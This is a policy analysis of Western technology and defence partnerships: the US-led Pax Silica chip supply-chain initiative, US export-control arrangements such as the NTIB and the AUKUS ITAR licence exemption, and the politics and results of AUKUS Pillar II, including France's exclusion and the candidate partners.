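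A government could sign the AI statement without joining the supply-chain declaration, as Bahrain did. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) lists it beside two full members, Qatar and the UAE. Estonia became an observer and signed the AI statement, which its Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026) calls the "Pax Silica Declaration on Artificial Intelligence", a name easily confused with that of the supply-chain declaration.

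Taiwan has signed neither the founding declaration nor an accession to it. According to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica*, it endorsed the declaration's principles in a separate joint statement. Focus Taiwan describes it as a "non-signatory participant", and it sent Isabel Hou, its deputy minister of digital affairs, to the June summit. This arrangement lets the other governments meet at ministerial level and sign documents while Taiwan takes part alongside them. Chip 4 could not have given Taiwan a similar status without losing one of its four members.

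This has done Taiwan little harm so far, because full members do not vote or receive any guaranteed benefit. Taiwan's place in the chip supply chain also depends on its factories, which its partners need regardless of its diplomatic status. Being in the outer ring would hurt Taiwan more if the members began to set common rules that Taiwanese companies had to follow.

### Did Pax Silica grow because joining costs little?

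India's entry suggests that it did. India was not part of the launch, and some at home complained that it had missed a chance to shape the initiative. Bhandari (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, had expected India to join eventually but not so soon. It signed ten weeks after the launch. Before joining Wassenaar in 2017, by contrast, it had rewritten its national control list.

The Netherlands joined in June despite its dispute with Washington over sales to China by ASML, the most important supplier of chipmaking machines. The Dutch government could sign the declaration without conceding or settling the dispute, because the signatories had promised only to cooperate in enforcing their own policies.

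Security standards have not kept countries out either. Israel, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates all signed within five weeks of the launch, although none of them belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Pax Silica membership is also a poor guide to which governments Washington trusts with its secrets, since two of the Five Eyes are not members. Canada takes part as an observer, and New Zealand has not signed.

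Light obligations cannot be the whole explanation, however, since Chip 4 had not demanded binding commitments either. South Korea hesitated even to attend a Chip 4 meeting in 2022, yet it was among the first to sign Pax Silica in 2025. Joining a group of four that included Taiwan would have looked like taking a side against China, whereas Pax Silica had seven signatories on its first day, did not name China and kept Taiwan's role separate. By then, American chip controls had also been in force for three years, so South Korean companies had already borne some of the costs that Seoul had feared.

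Governments had their own reasons to want American goodwill in 2026, and they could seek it by signing, which required little of them. Membership may require more later. Reuters reported in August that Washington planned to tell its partners to pick sides in the AI race with China. That would be awkward for any signatory that also wants to cooperate with Beijing. Kazakhstan and Singapore, for example, reportedly belong to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China leads.

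### Money and projects by late 2026

The State Department announced in March 2026 that it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, and hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), an article in a small online publication, could not establish how much of the American money Congress had approved or the department had spent, though Senate appropriators had asked the department for a strategy that covered the initiative.

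In August the State Department offered up to $50 million to pilot a system called PaxPass in Panama and possibly extend it to other countries. PaxPass would verify cargo cryptographically and use AI to decide which shipments to inspect. Trusted shippers would get through customs faster, and officials could look more closely at suspicious loads. Applications closed on 20 August, but Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmed winner by 17 November.

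This is the closest Pax Silica has come to helping with a denial coalition's work. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, an essay for the research group ORF America, Bean points out that tracking shipments could help governments enforce export controls on AI chips and minerals. A smuggler might still send chips through a port that does not use the system, so it would be most useful if many transit countries adopted it. That is a good reason to admit a country such as Panama, even though it does not make advanced chips.

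The largest plan is for the Philippines, where the two governments announced a 4,000-acre industrial zone in April. The intended site is in New Clark City, north of Manila, on land that a state agency manages. In May the agency's head said the United States had asked for American law to apply in the zone and for its personnel to have diplomatic immunity, and that Manila had refused. Helberg replied that his remarks had been taken out of context and that the aim was to give investors legal certainty.

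The plan has also met strong opposition from farmers' groups, environmentalists and left-wing parties, who object to the loss of land and to foreign control. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people were protesting in mid-November. Hosting the declaration's main project was politically damaging for the Philippine government, although signing the declaration had required almost nothing of it.

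Bean also mentions a training programme with Stanford University, the Foundry School Initiative, as one of the few tangible results. None of these projects had yet given a member a new factory, a secure supply of minerals or a guaranteed share of advanced chips. Some members may have won investment or technology through bilateral deals that they would have made anyway, and those gains would be hard to credit to Pax Silica.

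### The case for and against

Supporters argue that a loose group can draw on very different strengths. Helberg wanted Norway for its mineral reserves and its sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world. The Gulf states can offer capital and cheap energy, Chile and Kazakhstan have minerals, and Japan and South Korea have factories. Bean calls this a "hub-and-spoke" model, in which the United States arranges separate projects with the partners best suited to each. A Norwegian investment in a Chilean mine, for example, would not require either country to share military secrets with the other.

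The group's size may itself be useful. A mining company is more likely to invest outside China if it expects buyers in many countries to want its output, and 25 signatures are a stronger signal of that demand than four. But the signal weakens unless buyers sign contracts. Bean, who considers Pax Silica the best available forum for its purpose, wanted to see investment announcements, mineral purchase agreements or money from Congress by the group's first anniversary in December 2026.

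He also notes that critics commonly call the initiative non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and object that it leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico. The lack of binding duties is partly an advantage, because it let governments join without a long negotiation or a parliamentary fight over export controls. But it becomes a serious weakness if members want to rely on one another in a crisis, because nothing in the declaration would oblige a member with scarce chips or minerals to share them.

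Dependence on Washington is a greater problem. The State Department convenes the meetings, announces new members and proposes most of the projects. This has allowed quick decisions, and no member has a formal veto like Russia's in Wassenaar. But a future administration could neglect Pax Silica or attach conditions to it, and the other members would have no agreed procedure for objecting. The Elcano Royal Institute adds that Europe bargains poorly because it lacks a common industrial policy for chips, and that a fragmented Europe suits American interests. The EU's signature in June may have helped a little, but Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Italy still signed separately.

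Differences in members' security standards matter less while members share only projects and general information. They would matter much more if Washington used Pax Silica to decide who receives advanced chips or, as some members hope, access to AI models. Companies already seem to expect this. Middle East AI News reports that G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, announced an assurance framework in February 2026 designed to meet Pax Silica's compliance demands, although the founding declaration sets none.

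### An inner group of ten

On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed a third text at a "Founders Retreat" in San Francisco. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces it in full. The signatories were the seven founders plus Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India, the first ten governments to join Pax Silica. No EU country signed, and neither did Taiwan. The organisers may have invited only the earliest members, since there is no public sign that any others declined an invitation.

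The San Francisco Declaration goes further than the first declaration on what members should protect. It defines sensitive technologies to include goods, software, materials and knowledge whose theft or illicit transfer would give a hostile power a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. It also covers critical infrastructure such as ports, energy supplies and communications networks. The signatories call protecting all of this a "shared endeavor". The declaration is more an agreement on definitions than a system of controls, because the signatories still have no common list of items and no duty to refuse a sale.

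The Chinese government objected to the new text as if it had created a real bloc. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the ten of forming an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. The text imposes no blockade, but a smaller group could agree on one more easily than all 25 signatories could.

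The ten also proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, the use of AI in important industries, supply chains, secure industrial and shipping hubs, and the security of AI. According to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), a report by the Emirati state news agency WAM, participants discussed what the groups could deliver within six months. The security group would face the hardest membership question. If it exchanged details of vulnerabilities or agreed rules for protecting chips, the ten would need to trust one another's safeguards. They would also have to decide whether to involve Taiwan and the Netherlands, which control technology that none of the ten can replace.

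## Trusted defence suppliers in US law: the National Technology and Industrial Base and the AUKUS licence exemption

Pax Silica's declarations did not change any member's export rules. In defence, Congress has gone further by naming trusted partners in US law. Under the National Technology and Industrial Base (NTIB), companies and laboratories in Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand count as part of the US defence industry. The AUKUS licence exemption, in force since September 2024, lets approved organisations in Britain and Australia receive most American military technology without an ITAR licence. Britain and Australia had belonged to the NTIB for more than seven years when they got the exemption, and they had to change their own export rules to get it. New Zealand belongs to the NTIB but is not covered by the exemption.

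### One definition, five countries

Section 4801 of title 10 of the US Code defines the NTIB by location. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that it consists of the people and organisations that carry out military and dual-use research, production, maintenance and related work in the Five Eyes countries. These five countries have also long shared defence research through The Technical Cooperation Program. The definition names the countries, so only Congress can add or remove one.

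Congress set up the NTIB in the defence law for fiscal year 1993, when military spending was falling after the Cold War, and included Canada from the start. The US and Canadian defence industries were already closely linked. In 1941 the two countries' leaders agreed that each country should supply the other with the defence goods it was best able to make. A 1956 agreement gave Canadian firms equal consideration for Pentagon contracts, with some exceptions, according to *Lessons to Be Learned from the Country Export Exemption* (2002), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

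Congress had a different reason for adding Britain and Australia to the National Technology and Industrial Base in the law for fiscal year 2017. The American share of the world's research and development spending fell from about 69% in 1960 to around 30% by 2022, because other countries' spending grew faster. A Senate committee worried that universities and commercial companies were moving research abroad to avoid American export rules, and that adversaries might then get new technology more easily than the US military could. Congress added New Zealand in the law for fiscal year 2023.

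Membership mainly helps companies sell to the Pentagon. The Pentagon can restrict purchases of conventional ammunition to NTIB suppliers, and it must normally buy buses, some naval components and satellite star trackers (navigation sensors) from NTIB manufacturers. Some NTIB companies can also win contracts under national security programmes without a special finding that the award is in the national interest. But other rules favour American firms, such as the Buy American Act and the reservation of some contracts for small businesses. The NTIB has no joint governing body, only a council of American officials.

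None of this exempted British or Australian companies from ITAR. Each country had a defence trade treaty with the United States, but the Congressional Research Service describes the treaties' licensing exemptions as limited. Britain's treaty came into force in April 2012, according to GAO's *Country-Based Export License Exemptions*. The Nightly's *AUKUS*, an Australian news report, put the wait for American export approval at up to 18 months.

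| Country | Law that added it to the NTIB | Main exemption from ITAR licences |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Fiscal year 1993 | Its own, dating from 1954 and last renegotiated in 2001 |
| United Kingdom | Fiscal year 2017 | AUKUS exemption, from September 2024 |
| Australia | Fiscal year 2017 | AUKUS exemption, from September 2024 |
| New Zealand | Fiscal year 2023 | No equivalent |

### How Canada lost part of its exemption

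Since 1954, American regulations had let exporters send many unclassified defence items to Canada without a licence. In April 1999 the State Department narrowed the exemption, requiring licences for firearms, missiles, spacecraft and other items as well. It had concluded that buyers were using Canada to get American equipment to countries that could not buy it directly.

The department cited 19 criminal investigations and seizures to support its decision. Three involved completed diversions to China, Iran and Pakistan, and the rest were attempted diversions or technical violations. In one case, a Chinese national set up a Canadian company, used the exemption to buy a long-range infrared camera, shipped it to China and then ordered 400 more. In another, a major American defence company sent components to its own factory in Canada, which assembled communication systems for Pakistan. The State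 Department had refused to allow exports of such systems there.

These cases exposed both dishonest buyers and a gap in Canadian law. Canada did not control every item that the United States controlled, so a company could export some of them, such as radiation-hardened circuits, without a Canadian licence. During more than two years of negotiations, Canada extended its controls to the whole US munitions list and agreed to require American approval before anyone re-exported American items or transferred them within Canada. In April 2001 it began registering the people and companies eligible to receive items under the exemption.

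The United States broadened the exemption again on 30 May 2001, but did not restore the old version. The exemption once more covered some missile-related goods and military encryption devices, and it now included some defence services. But exporters needed a licence for more kinds of night-vision equipment and aircraft engine technology than before.

GAO found that the new version still depended heavily on exporters' honesty and judgement. Two companies shipping the same type of ammunition powder had received contradictory answers from the State Department about whether they needed a licence. US Customs had about 400 of its 7,500 inspectors working on exports across 301 ports, and it inspected less than 1% of exports. GAO warned that similar exemptions for other countries could worsen these problems. It recommended agreeing in advance which items both governments would control, who could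 access them and how the governments would enforce the rules.

### How the AUKUS exemption came about

Britain and Australia began negotiating in 2000 for exemptions like Canada's, but obtained one only after joining the United States in AUKUS in 2021. In the defence law for fiscal year 2024, Congress told the State Department to create an exemption for both countries once their export controls were comparable to American ones and they had exempted the United States in return.

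Australia made a larger legal change than Britain. Its 2023 bill created three criminal offences and restricted the sharing of defence technology with foreigners, even inside Australia, while allowing licence-free sharing with Britain and the United States. According to TRT World's *Australian law aims to enhance AUKUS tech-sharing, limits 'foreign' access*, the government meant the bill to replicate American controls. Britain issued an open general licence, which lets exporters ship to Australia and the United States without applying for permission each time.

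On 15 August 2024 the State Department announced that both countries had met the standard, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2024) reports. The exemption took effect on 1 September, and the department issued the final version in the U.S. Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) on 30 December 2025. A transfer qualifies if it meets these conditions:

- It takes place to or within the territory of the three countries.
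- Everyone involved is eligible. American companies must be registered with the State Department, while British and Australian companies must be authorised users, which means that they have accepted American compliance terms and passed a review by the governments. National government departments qualify automatically.
- The item or service is not on the Excluded Technology List.
- Its value is below the level at which the State Department must notify Congress, and it does not involve making significant military equipment abroad.

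Classified items can also qualify, but the three countries' ordinary secrecy rules still apply. For technology outside the exemption, the department must try to decide on export licences within 30 or 45 days, depending on the case. Canada gets this faster processing too.

Dual nationals had been a difficult subject in the Canadian negotiations. The AUKUS rules let a British or Australian citizen who also holds another nationality receive classified items if they work for an eligible organisation and have a security clearance from any of the three governments equivalent to the American "secret" level or higher. Employers still need to know their workers' nationalities, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Defence Industry Recruitment In Australia* (2026) warns that asking about them too early or too broadly could breach Australian discrimination law.

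After complaints that the exemption stopped at the three countries' borders, the State Department also added a separate exemption to the final version. It lets eligible parties move equipment elsewhere to support the three countries' armed forces on site, as long as the equipment originally left the United States with approval.

### Two transfers, one licence

An American manufacturer registered with the State Department can send night-vision goggles to a company in Adelaide without a licence if the company is an authorised user, the order is below the value limit, and the goggles are not on the exemption's list of excluded technologies. Exceeding a particular "figure of merit", a measure of how well night-vision devices perform, does not by itself put them on that list.

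The Australian company cannot then freely lend them to a customer in New Zealand, because sending them to a fourth country requires American authorisation. The same restriction applies to anything the company makes from American technical data received under the exemption.

If the Australian Department of Defence hired an American company for classified advice on a classified electronic intelligence system, the company would need the State Department's approval, in the form of a technical assistance agreement, even if it sent no American equipment or data. The State Department controls expertise as well as objects, and classified services directly related to such systems are on the list of exclusions from the licence exemption. However, the State Department clarified that using classified information does not by itself make the advice a classified service.

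### Licence-free trade so far

The Australian Department of Defence's *Australian defence industry reaping the benefits of AUKUS trade reforms* (2025) reports that by February 2025 over 210 Australian companies had gained access to the new arrangements and exported more than A$25 million of goods and services without licences. That was a small start, given that the British defence ministry expected the reforms to cover up to £500 million of British exports a year, according to European Security & Defence's *AUKUS trade breakthrough* (2024). By the end of 2025 the State Department counted over 700 authorised users in Britain and Australia.

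Exporters still needed many permits. From October to December 2025, Australia issued 53 permits for military goods or technology bound for the United States and 25 for the United Kingdom, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Export Controls Summary Report* (2026). These figures do not show what share of trade still needed a permit, because they leave out companies using the exemption.

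The State Department checked three months of licence requests for Britain and Australia against its list and estimated that the list would exclude about 18% of them from the exemption. It processed those requests in an average of 16.6 days. Other requests may have failed another condition, such as having an authorised user as the recipient, but companies still seem to have been applying for licences they did not need. In February 2026 American and Australian officials exchanged letters urging greater use of the exemptions. A joint factsheet, the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS* (2026), told industry to use them "rather than defaulting to licence applications".

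Companies complained to the State Department that becoming an authorised user was slow and burdensome, and that each country had its own list of excluded technologies. The department said the lists could not match perfectly because they rested on different national laws. One company objected that an entry on technology for submersible vessels would disrupt the projects AUKUS was meant to advance, but the department kept the entry. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary who signed the final rule, later told senators that the regulatory barriers around AUKUS were like a "fishing knot", according to Defense Daily's *State Dept*.

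On 30 May 2026 the three AUKUS defence ministers promised "expeditious and practical steps to narrow the list of excluded technologies". They named no technologies and set no deadline in the announcement, published as the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore* (2026). They also announced a joint project to develop equipment for uncrewed underwater vehicles, with deliveries from 2027.

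The State Department has since eased controls on some of these vehicles by another route. Effective 19 October 2026, it removed certain models weighing up to 8,000 pounds from the munitions list, unless they have advanced navigation, according to Mondaq's *State Department Issues Two New Rules Amending The ITAR* (2026). Those models now come under the Commerce Department's export rules. Perkins Coie's *Export Control Exemptions Facilitate US Defense And Sensitive Technology Trade* (2026) finds that these rules now treat Britain and Australia largely as they treat Canada.

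### Should Congress name the trusted countries?

Writing the exemption into law gave Britain and Australia a clear incentive to reform, because they knew what Congress required and that the State Department had to act once they met the conditions. The law also gives companies more reason to invest in joint work, because the department has less freedom to cut back an exemption that Congress ordered. In 1999 it cut back Canada's exemption by changing its own regulations. The department can still, however, add technologies to the list excluded from the AUKUS exemption.

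Bill Greenwalt, who had worked on legislative reform at the Pentagon, argued in TRT World's *Why is Australia's new proposed AUKUS legislation under fire?* that Australia had thrown away its "negotiating cards" in return for nothing but hope. He was too pessimistic about the exemption, which Australia got the following year. But he also warned that Australian technology would come under American control when companies developed it with the United States, and the rules on re-exporting products made from American technical data partly support this warning.

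A list of countries set in law is slow to change. Britain and Australia received their exemption 24 years after negotiations began. When one company asked the State Department to include Canada in the AUKUS arrangement, the department replied that the law provided only for Britain and Australia. Canada therefore keeps a separate exemption with different terms, although it has been a trusted supplier for longer than either country.

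The choice of countries also depends heavily on politics and history. The Congressional Research Service notes that Switzerland, South Korea, Germany and Israel, all outside the NTIB, rank among the world's most innovative economies. New Zealand is a member, although it is the only one that does not fly the F-35 fighter, which 20 countries operate. Congress has told the Pentagon to study whether to add Israel. It has not ordered a general review of which countries would contribute most, but such a review would be a better way to choose industrial partners. Adding members could bring in useful technology, but the Service warns that it could also make joint work harder to coordinate and create new security risks.

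Countries outside the list can end up worse off than before. Chennupati Jagadish, president of the Australian Academy of Science, said the Australian bill expanded the country's backyard to include its two partners but also raised the fence around it, according to TRT World. Researchers would need permits to share controlled technology with people from other countries, and about a third of Australia's research students came from abroad. Australia accepted these restrictions because the United States would not lower its own barriers without them. Researchers from other partners, such as Japan, South Korea, France and Germany, could also face the new restrictions, although their countries had no part in the bargain.

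The State Department is preparing a more flexible alternative. ExecutiveGov's *ITAR Sprint Advances General License, Faster Reviews* reports that a planned general licence would pre-approve shipments of specified items to a small group of "highly trusted foreign governments". The department could probably add a government to this group faster than Congress could amend a law, but it could also remove one more easily. The licence would therefore suit sales to allied armed forces better than joint research between companies, because companies need to know they can still exchange technology years into a project.

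## AUKUS: France left out, and the candidates for Pillar II

AUKUS, the partnership that the licence exemption was designed to serve, began with a split between allies. In September 2021 Australia dropped a contract for French submarines in favour of nuclear-powered ones using American and British technology, after months of talks that the three governments had kept from France. France is not part of Pillar I, which covers the submarines, or Pillar II, which covers other advanced military technology. In 2024 the members began consulting Japan, Canada, New Zealand and South Korea about joining individual Pillar II projects, though not about membership. Japan has gone furthest of the four, but its best-documented contribution so far is a two-day exercise.

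### The French contract and the secret talks

In 2016 Australia chose DCNS, a shipbuilder mostly owned by the French state and soon renamed Naval Group, to design 12 diesel-electric submarines based on France's nuclear-powered Barracuda class. By 2021 the programme was running late and its estimated cost had reached about A$90 billion. Australian officials also doubted that diesel-electric boats, which must come near the surface to recharge their batteries, could stay hidden from Chinese forces in the decades ahead.

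Prime Minister Scott Morrison's government approached Britain about nuclear propulsion early in 2021, and the two governments then took the idea to Washington. Morrison, Boris Johnson and Joe Biden discussed it at the G7 summit in Cornwall that June. A few days later Morrison dined with President Emmanuel Macron in Paris. He later said he had made clear to Macron that conventional submarines might no longer meet Australia's needs, but he did not reveal the talks with Britain and the United States. On 30 August French and Australian ministers issued a joint statement that still affirmed the importance of the submarine programme.

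The three leaders announced AUKUS on 15 September. French ministers said they had learned of the cancellation only hours earlier, and Jean-Yves Le Drian, the foreign minister, called it a "stab in the back". Two days later France recalled its ambassadors from Washington and Canberra, the first time it had recalled its ambassador to the United States. It left its ambassador in London, and French ministers deliberately treated Britain as a minor participant. Biden and Macron spoke on 22 September and agreed that open consultation among allies would have helped. Both ambassadors had returned to their posts by the end of October.

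### Why the three left France out

The choice of reactor explains much of why France was left out. American and British submarines run on highly enriched uranium, and their reactors last as long as the boat. French reactors use less enriched fuel and need refuelling about every ten years. Australia has no nuclear power industry, so it would have depended on France for that work, and Morrison cited this as a reason for not asking France for a nuclear version of the Barracuda. Britain has built its submarine reactors with American help since a 1958 agreement between the two countries, so it needed Washington's consent to pass on the technology. France had no part in that agreement, and once Australia had chosen the American and British type of reactor, France had nothing essential to contribute to Pillar I.

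The three governments told France nothing about the talks. Australia had a practical motive for secrecy, because if France had learned of the talks and they had then failed, Australia might have been left with a damaged French contract and no alternative. France could also have lobbied against the plan in Washington while Biden was still deciding. Secrecy made the negotiation easier but added to the damage afterwards, since much of the French anger was about the deception.

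Distrust of France's ability to keep secrets is a weaker explanation. France ranked below Britain and Australia in American intelligence sharing, but it was a nuclear-armed NATO ally, and Britain had agreed in 2010 to share nuclear warhead research facilities with it. Governments that trusted France that much could have told it that Australia was changing its procurement plans.

France's Indo-Pacific policy may have mattered more for Pillar II, which involves no reactors. France has territories and more than a million citizens in the Indian and Pacific oceans, so it had an interest in the region's security. But Macron wanted France and Europe to keep some independence from Washington in dealing with China, while Morrison was tying Australia more closely to the United States. The three leaders did not cite this difference in public, so its influence is an inference. They may simply have built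 Pillar II around the countries already negotiating over submarines.

### What the rupture cost

Australia paid most of the measurable cost. In June 2022 the new prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a €555 million settlement (about A$830 million) with Naval Group. He put total spending on the cancelled programme, which delivered no submarines, at A$3.4 billion.

The diplomatic damage is harder to measure but seems to have faded. The European Union postponed a round of trade talks with Australia in October 2021, and in February 2022 France revised its Indo-Pacific strategy to limit cooperation with Australia to individual cases. Relations improved after Morrison lost office that May. In December 2023 France and Australia agreed a plan for closer cooperation that included better access to each other's military facilities. By June 2025 Australia was seeking a security pact with the EU,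 according to the risk consultancy RANE's *U.S. Review of AUKUS Pillar I Puts Pact on Shaky Ground* (2025). France evidently did not stop its European partners from dealing with Canberra. It is much harder to tell from outside how the episode affected France's willingness to share technology with the three AUKUS members.

### What Pillar II offers outsiders

Pillar II covers eight fields. Six are technologies: undersea capabilities, quantum technology, artificial intelligence and autonomy, cyber, hypersonic weapons and defences against them, and electronic warfare. The other two, innovation and information sharing, are ways of working that apply to all six.

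The members have talked of involving other allies since 2022. In April 2024 their defence ministers announced principles for doing so, saying they would consider a country's technology, finances and industrial strengths, its ability to protect sensitive information and its effect on stability in the region. They named Japan as the first possible partner. In September Biden, Albanese and the new British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said in their *Joint Statement by President Biden, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese of Australia* (2024) that they were exploring work with Japan on maritime autonomous systems (uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles) and "consulting with" three new candidates, Canada, New Zealand and South Korea, to identify possibilities. The Japan Times (2024) took the emphasis on Japan as a sign that its talks might be advancing faster than the others.

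The offer is to take part in "specific projects", which is much less than full membership. David Andrews of the Australian National University pointed out in *Let AUKUS be AUKUS*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that the members had no plan to admit anyone fully. A country that joins one project gets no general right to see the members' other work and remains outside the AUKUS licence exemption. Tom Corben of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney warns that if the three members develop their own security standard, Japan could end up in a lower tier, able to cooperate easily only inside "bubbles" created for particular projects.

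Andrews sees a conflict between the two pillars. Submarine reactors require a closed group with the strictest security, while strengthening allies across the Indo-Pacific requires an open group that accepts more risk. He proposed formally separating the pillars, which would also help governments such as New Zealand's and Japan's explain to voters that joining an underwater drone project does not mean endorsing nuclear-powered submarines.

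### Japan's head start

Japan would bring the most to Pillar II. In *Optimal Partner*, Austin Wu, an analyst intern at the American branch of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), argues for admitting Japan ahead of the other three candidates. He cites ASPI's finding that Japan is among the top five countries for research in eight of 64 critical technologies. He also points to Japan's large shipbuilding industry and experience running defence projects with other countries. In August 2025, Australia chose an upgraded Japanese design, the Mogami class, for its new frigates, which gave Japan its first large export of an advanced weapons system.

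Some Japanese politicians have wanted Japan to do more than join individual AUKUS projects. In November 2023 the former prime minister Taro Aso proposed in Canberra that AUKUS become "JAUKUS". *The JAUKUS Option Revisited*, from the Stockholm institute ISDP, treats the idea mainly as a political signal to China over Taiwan. In 2024 Australia and Britain were reportedly less keen than the United States to invite Japan. They wanted to settle problems in the existing three-way cooperation first, and Washington had not yet accepted their export controls as comparable to its own.

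The main obstacles on Japan's side have been weak secrecy laws, which it is now reforming, and limits on arms exports. Japan got around the export limits for the frigates by classifying the sale as "joint development", which the rules allowed, according to The Strategist's *Under Takaichi, JAUKUS is increasingly plausible* (2026). In April 2026 the government ended its general ban on exporting lethal weapons, according to *Япония держит равнение на Францию и Финляндию*, published by the Azerbaijani news site Haqqin.az. It can now sell them to 17 countries with which it has defence agreements, including the United States.

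A contributor to The Strategist argued in 2023 that Japan could not join Pillar II without closer legal alignment. By March 2026 he had almost reversed that view, but he still thought Japan "not yet ready". He considered protecting universities and research institutes from foreign interference the least resolved problem, because a new law cannot by itself create the habits of caution that Australian universities have been developing since 2019. Protecting universities matters more for Pillar II than for buying finished weapons, since much of the work on quantum technology and AI takes place in them.

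Japan took part in a Pillar II exercise on 16 and 17 July 2025, off Jervis Bay in Australia. Until then it had only observed, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Japan’s participation in an experimental exercise on maritime autonomous systems* (2025). The four countries tested underwater communication by sound, which lets an operator give a submerged vehicle new orders without making it surface. The trial was useful and fairly safe for the members because they could test whether the equipment worked together without opening the rest of Pillar II to Japan. Discussions about further projects have continued since.

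### Canada, South Korea and New Zealand

Canada would be easier to trust with secrets than Japan because it belongs to Five Eyes and has long industrial ties with the United States, although Wu considers its market smaller and its economy less innovative than Japan's. In June 2025, Australia was sponsoring Canada's entry to Pillar II, but RANE thought Washington might resist.

Disputes between Ottawa and Washington have since given the Americans further reasons to resist. Canada is reviewing its purchase of American F-35 fighters and considering other suppliers. In November 2026 the Pentagon accused it of failing as a credible defence partner (Euronews, *Pentagon accuses Canada of failing as a credible defence partner*, 2026). The complaints concern spending and the fighter review, not Canada's ability to keep secrets, which suggests that a country can pass the security test and still be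 held up by a political dispute.

South Korea has a large arms industry, shipyards and expertise in hypersonic weapons, and it has openly asked to take part. But the security researcher Sang Hun Seok writes in RUSI's *Expanding AUKUS Pillar 2* that the country depends heavily on trade with China, that its parties disagree over foreign policy, and that the candidates' existing laws against espionage are insufficient. Wu adds that South Korea would focus on North Korea, which could distract Pillar II from China. That objection applies less to technologies such as cyber defence or underwater surveillance, which would be useful against either country.

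Seok assumed in 2024 that other allies were very unlikely to want the submarine technology in Pillar I. South Korea has since begun to pursue nuclear-powered submarines. In September 2026, a North Korean state commentary complained about this and accused Washington of trying to extend AUKUS to South Korea and Japan, according to the Reuters report in MarineLink's *North Korea claims that the US nuclear submarine program justifies its own*. The accusation is propaganda, and a submarine programme would not make South Korea a member of AUKUS. But if Washington helps with the programme, South Korea might obtain some of the most sensitive technology bilaterally while still waiting to join a less sensitive Pillar II project.

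New Zealand has the least obvious contribution. The Asia Society Policy Institute's *Expand AUKUS Pillar Two*, a memo written for the Trump administration, cites Japan's manufacturing and South Korea's hypersonics and shipbuilding, but for New Zealand and Canada it relies on their membership of the Five Eyes. In a briefing released under freedom of information law, the New Zealand Ministry of Defence said it was still trying to determine "where we can add value", and that the cabinet had not made a decision or set a date for one.

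New Zealand's nuclear ban does not rule out joining Pillar II, but AUKUS is widely associated with nuclear submarines, which makes any involvement harder to defend at home. New Zealand also depends heavily on trade with China. It is unclear who would decide whether to join after the election of 7 November 2026. Chatham House's *Will New Zealand’s election change its foreign policy?* (2026) reports that the outgoing coalition had sought closer relations with the United States. The Queenslander's *Palestine, defence, aid in dispute this NZ election* (2026) reports that one side of politics is less enthusiastic about working with Washington under Trump.

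The coalition lost its majority in the final results on 27 November. Both main parties are now negotiating with a small party. During the campaign its leader, Wong, ruled out joining a government in which Winston Peters remained foreign minister. News.at's *Rechte Regierung verliert Mehrheit in Neuseeland* (2026) expects the talks to last weeks or even months, so an early decision on Pillar II is unlikely.

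### What Pillar II has delivered

David Nockels, the official who leads Australia's work on Pillar II, often hears that it has produced nothing in five years. That "could not be further from the truth", he told companies in mid-2026 in the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* (2026), explaining that much of the work is classified. He listed what he could discuss from the previous year or so:

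- The members flew joint tests of hypersonic vehicles and compared quantum clocks, which could help ships and aircraft navigate without satellites.
- They ran AI software on an Australian patrol aircraft for the first time, to help its crew sort through data from floating sonar sensors.
- Operators in Australia controlled a large British underwater vehicle, Excalibur, while it was in British waters.
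- In late 2025 they tested about 30 pieces of industry equipment in their most complex exercise to date.

These results are real, but nearly all of them are tests. Officials also use the word "deploy" loosely. Biden and his colleagues said in September 2024 that the three countries were already deploying the sonar software across their shared systems, yet it was first used on an Australian aircraft ten months later, at an exercise. Classified projects may have gone further, but outsiders cannot check their results and so cannot credit Pillar II with them.

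The members have also run competitions for companies, including one on underwater communication and control that drew more than 275 entries from the three countries. Australia awarded three winners over A$6 million in total, and Britain divided £3 million among four. These are modest sums for defence development, but the competitions helped the governments find smaller suppliers. Trade has grown faster. Australian companies had exported more than A$460 million under the licence exemption by mid-2026, though they could have made many of those sales without any Pillar II project.

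AUKUS's future was uncertain for several months in 2025. The Pentagon began reviewing it that June, mainly because of fears that selling submarines to Australia would leave the US Navy short of them. The review ended in December with AUKUS intact, and John Healey, the British defence secretary, spoke of a "reboot", according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth counterparts praise AUKUS commitment after arrangement survives Pentagon review* (2025).

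On 30 May 2026, the defence ministers announced Pillar II's first "signature project", a joint project on payloads for uncrewed undersea vehicles, such as sensors or weapons. According to the UK government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026), each country will first develop its own payloads for a different purpose, built so that all three can use them. Joint development and production will follow. Britain expects the first capabilities to be in service in 2027.

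The schedule is realistic largely because the first stage requires little joint invention. Nockels said Australia would concentrate on payloads it was already considering for its own forces. Making these payloads interchangeable is still worthwhile, since a British vehicle could then carry an Australian sensor without a long redesign. But the first deliveries in 2027 will mostly show that the three countries can agree on standards, not yet that they can invent something together faster than each could alone.

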